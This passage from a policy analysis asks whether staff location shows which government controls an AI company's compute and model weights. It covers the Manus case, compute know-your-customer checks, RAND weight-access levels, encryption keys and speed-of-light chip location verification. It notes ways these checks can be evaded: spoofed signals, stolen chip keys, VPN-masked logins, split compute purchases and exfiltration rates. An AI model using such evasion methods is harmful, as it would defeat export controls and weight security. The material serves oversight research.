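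The case shows even less about training compute. Manus said it had processed more than 147 trillion tokens by December 2025. That must have taken a great many chips, but they were running models rather than training them, and many presumably belonged to the model suppliers. None of the reports suggests that China could have switched the chips off.

### Moving staff out, and keeping them in

Large companies can also relocate staff without relocating the company itself. In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had asked 700 to 800 staff in China who worked on AI and cloud computing to consider transferring to the United States, Ireland, Australia or New Zealand. Microsoft confirmed offering some employees an optional transfer and described such offers as a normal part of running a global business. It did not confirm the number, which came from unnamed sources.

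Microsoft's offer to transfer staff out of China came as Washington was tightening its controls on AI technology, which may have been part of the reason for it. A transfer would have changed which government could most easily compel the employee, but not Microsoft's status as an American company or the location of its data centres and models. Chinese police could not detain an engineer who had moved from Beijing to Dublin, though they might still be able to put pressure on her through her parents.

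China has reportedly tried to limit movement in the other direction. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal, again citing unnamed people, reported that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities apparently worried that travellers might reveal confidential information or be detained by the Americans. The following month The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been told they could not travel freely and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding passports. Neither report was based on a published rule, so it is hard to say how many people the restrictions covered or how strictly they were enforced.

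The evidence that China has tried to stop whole companies from leaving is a little better. The Commission says Beijing ordered one start-up, MiroMind, not to relocate, and gave similar warnings to Moonshot and StepFun. According to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, other start-ups with Chinese founders have dropped plans to move abroad. If this continues, staff location could become a better proxy for Chinese companies, because fewer of them will be able to move their staff out of China. But the companies that do leave will be unusual, perhaps because they have permission or because Beijing considers them unimportant.

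### What a move is evidence of

Moving a team is still better evidence of a real change than registering a company. Anyone can register a Singapore company for a few hundred dollars without meaning to run anything from there, so registration is very weak evidence of where a company will operate. Moving engineers requires finding them visas and homes, and some will refuse to go. Manus also gave up its Chinese users and dismissed a large part of its staff.

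TMTPost reported that Manus was offering AI engineers in Singapore between $8,000 and $16,000 a month. At those rates, 40 engineers would cost between $3.8 million and $7.7 million a year. That is a lot to spend just to have a Singapore address, which suggests that the founders intended to run the company from there. Operational control probably moved with them, since the people who maintained the product could hardly have done so from a closed office.

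However, even $7.7 million is only about 0.4% of the $2 billion that Meta reportedly paid, so a company that wanted to look less Chinese to attract an American buyer could easily afford it. The cost of a move is therefore decent evidence of where a company's managers want to work, but much weaker evidence that their old government has lost its power over them. Manus's managers could move, but they could not decide whether China would give up its claim.

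Zhou (2026), a Beijing lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that moving a headquarters or cutting the workforce in China may not take a deal outside the review if the technology, people or data are still closely connected to the country. He does not say how much connection is enough. The Chambers article also describes the boundary as unclear, so a company planning to leave cannot know in advance whether its move will take it outside the review.

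### Would location history predict control better?

A present-day headcount omits the years of work that China treated as the basis of its claim. A simple alternative is to measure how long the company's staff have worked in each country. Assuming the move happened at the end of June 2025, Butterfly Effect's main team was in China for 39 of the 45 months from April 2022 through December 2025. By this measure, China accounts for 87% of the company's history, although it had none of the headcount at the time of the sale.

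For Manus, the history is clearly the better guide to which government might intervene. But one case chosen because a government intervened cannot show that the measure works in general. The Commission names three other companies with Chinese roots that moved abroad: HeyGen, which went to Los Angeles, and Wiz.ai and Tabcut, which went to Singapore. It describes the Manus decision as China's first public block on foreign investment in its AI sector, so none of the three had faced a public order of that kind. That may be because they never tried to sell to a company like Meta. China also did not publicly challenge Manus's move in the roughly five months before the sale.

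Location history can also mislead. Google DeepMind spent its first years in London, so counting those years would give Britain more weight than current headcount does, even though power over the laboratory has been moving to California. Location history seems useful for finding governments that might have a claim on a company, but unreliable for choosing between them. An analyst would do better to record it alongside current staff location than to combine the two in one score.

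Where staff used to work should also be better evidence of where weights are than of where compute is. If engineers trained a model in Beijing and then moved to Singapore, a copy might still be on a server belonging to a Beijing affiliate, so their old office is an obvious place to ask about. But knowing which cluster the company rented two years ago doesn't help find the one it rents today.

To test any of this, researchers would need a list of AI companies that had moved, including those that attracted no attention. For each company, they would need the number of technical staff in each country every few months, the dates when it developed its main products, and a record of any affiliates it left behind. They would also need to know whether the old government later tried to stop a sale, transfer or release, and whether it succeeded. They could then check whether a company's history predicted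 those attempts better than its headcount just before them. There has been only one public order in China's AI sector so far, so there probably won't be enough cases for some years.

The staff data would be worst for companies leaving China, because so few people there have public profiles. Engineers who move to Singapore may create a profile and add their old job in Beijing, which would recover part of the history, but most of the colleagues who stay behind won't. If 40 of 120 people moved and only those 40 had profiles, an analyst would conclude that the Beijing office had been a third of its true size.

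Family and property ties are even harder to measure. They may explain why someone who has emigrated still answers a summons, but no dataset covers them, and collecting such details about individual engineers would be intrusive and possibly dangerous for them. For most companies, an analyst will have to treat these ties as unknown.

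## What evidence would show control more directly?

A developer should know where its chips are and who can copy its models. Its cloud provider also knows where the chips are, and a government with the right legal powers can demand records from either company. Workforce location is a substitute for those records, most of which outsiders never see.

| Evidence | What it mainly bears on | Who can get it |
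|---|---|---|
| Cloud contracts and customer checks | Compute | Developer, provider, regulators; sometimes the public |
| Lists and logs of access to weights | Weights | Developer, its auditors, courts |
| Custody of encryption keys | Weights | Developer and whoever runs its key system |
| Verified chip location | Compute | Chip maker, data-centre operator, regulators |
| Ownership filings | Corporate control of both | Anyone, in many countries |
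| Required disclosures about training | Either, depending on the law | Regulators; the public gets a part |

### Contracts and customer checks

A cloud contract can show who is paying, for how much compute, in which region, and when the provider may cut the customer off. It can also mislead, because the signatory may be a purchasing subsidiary, as when Apex signed Alibaba's agreement with Megaspeed, and because the customer may sublet the chips or leave them idle.

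Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to identify customers and their owners, watch for unusual transactions and report suspicious ones. In 2023, Microsoft and some researchers suggested extending KYC to computing. Egan and Heim (2023) set out a detailed plan for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. At the time, American cloud providers had no duty to verify who was renting their advanced chips.

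The plan starts with the chip-hours for which providers bill each customer. Providers can convert these into a total number of operations without looking at the customer's data. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a customer who has used 70 million H100-hours could have done about 10²⁶ operations. Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, and checking customers before they reached it.

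The provider would then collect the company's registered office, its directors and senior managers, and the nationalities and home addresses of its owners and key personnel. It would ask what the compute was for and who else would use it. It would also watch for signs of a link to a country of concern, including logins from there and large data flows in either direction, and report high-risk customers to the government.

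The login records are particularly useful because they show where the staff who use the chips are, without counting the sales team. But good security can make the recorded locations wrong. RAND advises laboratories to let remote staff reach sensitive systems only through a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through the company's gateway. If the gateway is in Singapore, an engineer in Shanghai may appear to be logging in from Singapore.

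A provider also can't easily check what a customer says it is doing. Training a model and serving it to millions of users both take many chips, although how the customer wants them connected can hint at their use. Customers can try to stay under the threshold by dividing their work among several providers, as people split bank deposits to stay below the $10,000 at which American banks must report them. Providers could share information to catch this, but Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict such sharing. Providers might also neglect their reporting duties, as American banks largely did from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

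The closest rule now in force is section 744.24. According to National Law Review, BIS expects chip sellers under this rule to keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks. The rule is narrower than the 2023 plan in one respect, because the checks are meant to find customers with links to listed countries, whereas Egan and Heim wanted providers to check every very large customer. They also opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access, partly because a provider can measure rented compute and shut it off at any time. Under both the rule and the plan, the records go to companies and officials, and an outside analyst sees them only if they are disclosed in a court case, a leak or a company filing.

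### Who can read or copy the weights

The most direct evidence of control over weights is the list of people with permission to access them and a log of what those people did. RAND's 2024 study defines five levels of laboratory security, and even the lowest includes a log of which account accessed the weights and when. At the second level, the laboratory keeps its logs in a system that nobody can edit.

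The log alone is not enough, because it won't show people who have permission to copy the weights but have never done so, or copies outside the logged system. At its second security level, RAND accepts that there may be untracked copies inside a laboratory's network. Starting at the third level, the laboratory must keep its weights in a few centrally managed places where researchers can't simply make another copy.

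The third level also limits how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 may run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. In a laboratory of 4,000 people, those 20 would be 0.5% of the staff.

These groups differ greatly in how quickly they could extract a model. RAND suggests that a researcher using the restricted interface might get an output quota of one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need 130 years to extract a model the size of Kimi K3 (1,560 gigabytes), and 50 people pooling their quotas would need about two years and seven months. One of the 20 people who can make copies could do it in an afternoon with the necessary approvals. RAND recommends that several people approve each full copy, including a senior executive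 such as the chief information security officer. An analyst who knew only that "170 people have access" would therefore not know much.

These are recommendations, and laboratories may do something quite different. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless a laboratory cuts access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Laboratories have disclosed a little about their practice since then. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic said that it had introduced two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on the flow of data out of its systems. Outsiders can't tell from this which countries the two people are in.

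Encryption keys are a second source of evidence about who has control. If a laboratory encrypts its stored weights, whoever can use the key decides whether a copy is usable. Destroying the only key makes every encrypted copy useless, wherever it is, which is the closest thing to deleting a model remotely. Where the key is stored matters much less than who can use it, since an engineer in Toronto may be able to authorise the use of a key on a server in Frankfurt.

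Key records can mislead if someone has a spare key or can recover a lost one. RAND recommends ruling out every means of recovering a lost key only at its fifth and highest security level, so at most laboratories an administrator or supplier may have another way to get the key. Keys also don't protect decrypted copies, which normally include the one the chips are using. Confidential computing decrypts weights only inside a protected part of the hardware that the machine's owner can't read. RAND's experts were keen on it but considered it immature in mid-2024. If it works well, a cloud provider could have physical custody of a model without being able to copy it. It would also make customer checks harder, because the provider would be less able to tell what its customer was doing.

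### Where a chip is

Customs records show where chips entered a country, but the chips may move afterwards. A chip could report its own position by satellite, but data-centre walls block the signal. Equipment costing about $200 can also fake the signal, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the American think tank IAPS. The study instead recommends a method that depends on the speed of light.

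A landmark server, which is a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key, which identifies it, and returns the signed number. The server measures how long this takes. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

Suppose an operator says a chip is in Johor, and a landmark server in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum, and the signal travelled both ways, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away (300 × 4 ÷ 2). In ordinary glass fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is 400 kilometres. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip isn't in China. It could still be in Singapore or on the Indonesian island of Batam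 instead of in Johor.

If the reply takes 40 milliseconds instead, the limit rises to 6,000 kilometres, which includes Beijing and all of South-East Asia. The chip may have gone to China, or it may be in Johor behind a congested connection. An operator can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a slow reply is only a reason to investigate, even though a quick one rules out distant locations.

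Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip has to be inside all of their circles. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this to reject false claims about where a rented chip is. Errors can arise when a measuring computer's registered location is wrong. This was evidently the case for one of the 169 that responded in the study, because it reported a round trip of under a millisecond, which was impossible from its registered location.

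Some systems estimate the actual distance from typical internet delays, which is more precise but easier to cheat. IAPS warns that a private fibre line can make a chip seem closer than it is. Theft of the chip's identity is a more serious problem, because another device near the server could then answer in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, points out that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. It proposes recognising each chip by quirks of its hardware, which has worked in small tests.

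Even perfect location checks would not identify the user. The measured delay would be the same whether Alibaba or a Japanese bank rented the chip. Verified location shows which state could send police to the building, but it would not have distinguished Megaspeed's lawful customers from any unlawful ones, provided the chips stayed in Malaysia.

Researchers mostly agree that the method is practical, but agree less on how useful it is. IAPS estimated that setting up a system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, from September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and argues that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends combining signal delay with physical inspections to follow up leads.

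The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress has been considering, would make location verification a condition of exporting advanced AI chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In mid-November the Senate was still deciding whether to put it in the annual defence bill. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the bill would accept site inspections or sworn statements as well as signals from the chip. These vary in strength as evidence, since an inspection covers one day and a sworn statement is only as reliable as the person who signs it. An early draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have let companies with American headquarters certify their own chips if the Commerce Secretary was satisfied with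 their controls.

The bill would only locate chips, not give anyone the power to disable them. One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans to propose a measure next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before going online. Whoever issued the licences would then have real control over compute, wherever the chips and the customer's staff were.

Nvidia's position has shifted. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this," but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which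 chips they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as three clusters of the size ByteDance planned in Malaysia. Nvidia will also inspect some sites, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia hasn't announced any penalties for customers who don't comply.

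### Filings and required disclosures

Ownership filings are the best of these sources for someone with no special access. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that works largely from public records, used corporate ownership to investigate a $4.6 billion chip importer, presumably Megaspeed. Singapore's filings also showed the Apex prepayment, and DeepMind's British accounts showed that it owned almost no computers, neither of which a staff count would have uncovered.

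Filings can be a year out of date, and they don't record who has the passwords. Disclosure thresholds also leave gaps. The American definition that Egan and Heim cite counts someone as a beneficial owner if they own at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it. Five allies with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, and an investigator would need evidence that they were acting together to show substantial control.

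Few laws have directly required developers to report where their compute is located or who holds their model weights. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest. Under it, companies had to report to the government the location of very large computing clusters and who owned and possessed the weights of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

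Current laws require less than this. The EU's AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document how much compute they used and how long training took, and to give this to regulators on request. They have to publish only a summary of the training data. California requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. A developer could probably satisfy both laws without naming a single country where it has chips or staff with access. These disclosures are therefore better evidence of whether a company has thought about control than of where that control is located.

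### Narrowing the workforce data

An analyst without any of the private records can still make better use of public staff data. The method below is a proposal that no study has validated.

The analyst would first count three kinds of staff separately in each country: people who run training jobs, people who maintain the clusters and storage, and people who manage security and access. RAND's advice supports this split, since RAND singles out staff who configure storage or keep systems running as people whose mistakes could expose the weights. The analyst would also count researchers separately, because they are the best guide to know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some know-how can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation.

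Suppose an analyst finds 1,000 profiles for a company with offices in two countries.

| Role | Country A | Country B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research | 220 | 60 |
| Training operations and infrastructure | 8 | 32 |
| Security | 3 | 7 |
| Everyone else | 469 | 201 |
| Total | 700 | 300 |

Country A has 70% of the staff and 79% of the researchers, but Country B has 39 of the 50 people (78%) in operations, infrastructure and security. Someone who can stop a training run or copy the weights is therefore more likely to be in Country B. Combining the rows into one score would hide this difference, and any formula for combining them would be arbitrary, so the analyst should publish the rows as they are.

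Groups this small need checking by hand because a few misclassified profiles can distort them. Job titles are also ambiguous, since a "security engineer" may protect model weights or employees' laptops. Job advertisements help because they often name the office and describe the systems a new employee will work on.

The second step is to record where the chief executive, the heads of research and infrastructure, and the chief information security officer work. Under RAND's recommendations, the security officer might have to approve any full copy of the weights. These executives are few enough for the analyst to look up individually. Their locations would have revealed the shift of Google DeepMind's daily management to California, which barely changed the headcount.

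Better software won't help this method find people who don't advertise their jobs. RAND recommends that laboratories at its fourth security level treat details of how they protect weights as sensitive, and a careful laboratory may well ask the staff involved not to make their jobs public. The people who matter most would then be the most likely to be missing, especially at the most secure companies. The method also leaves out the cloud provider's technicians. It should therefore be more useful for finding countries that have some access than for ruling countries out.

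To test workforce location as a proxy for control, a dozen laboratories could confidentially tell a trusted auditor which country has the most people able to copy their weights and which has the most people able to stop a training run. Analysts would submit their answers beforehand, once using total headcount and once using the separate counts, and the auditor would publish only how often each method was right. With twelve laboratories, a difference of ten correct answers to eight could easily be luck, but ten to three would be hard to dismiss.
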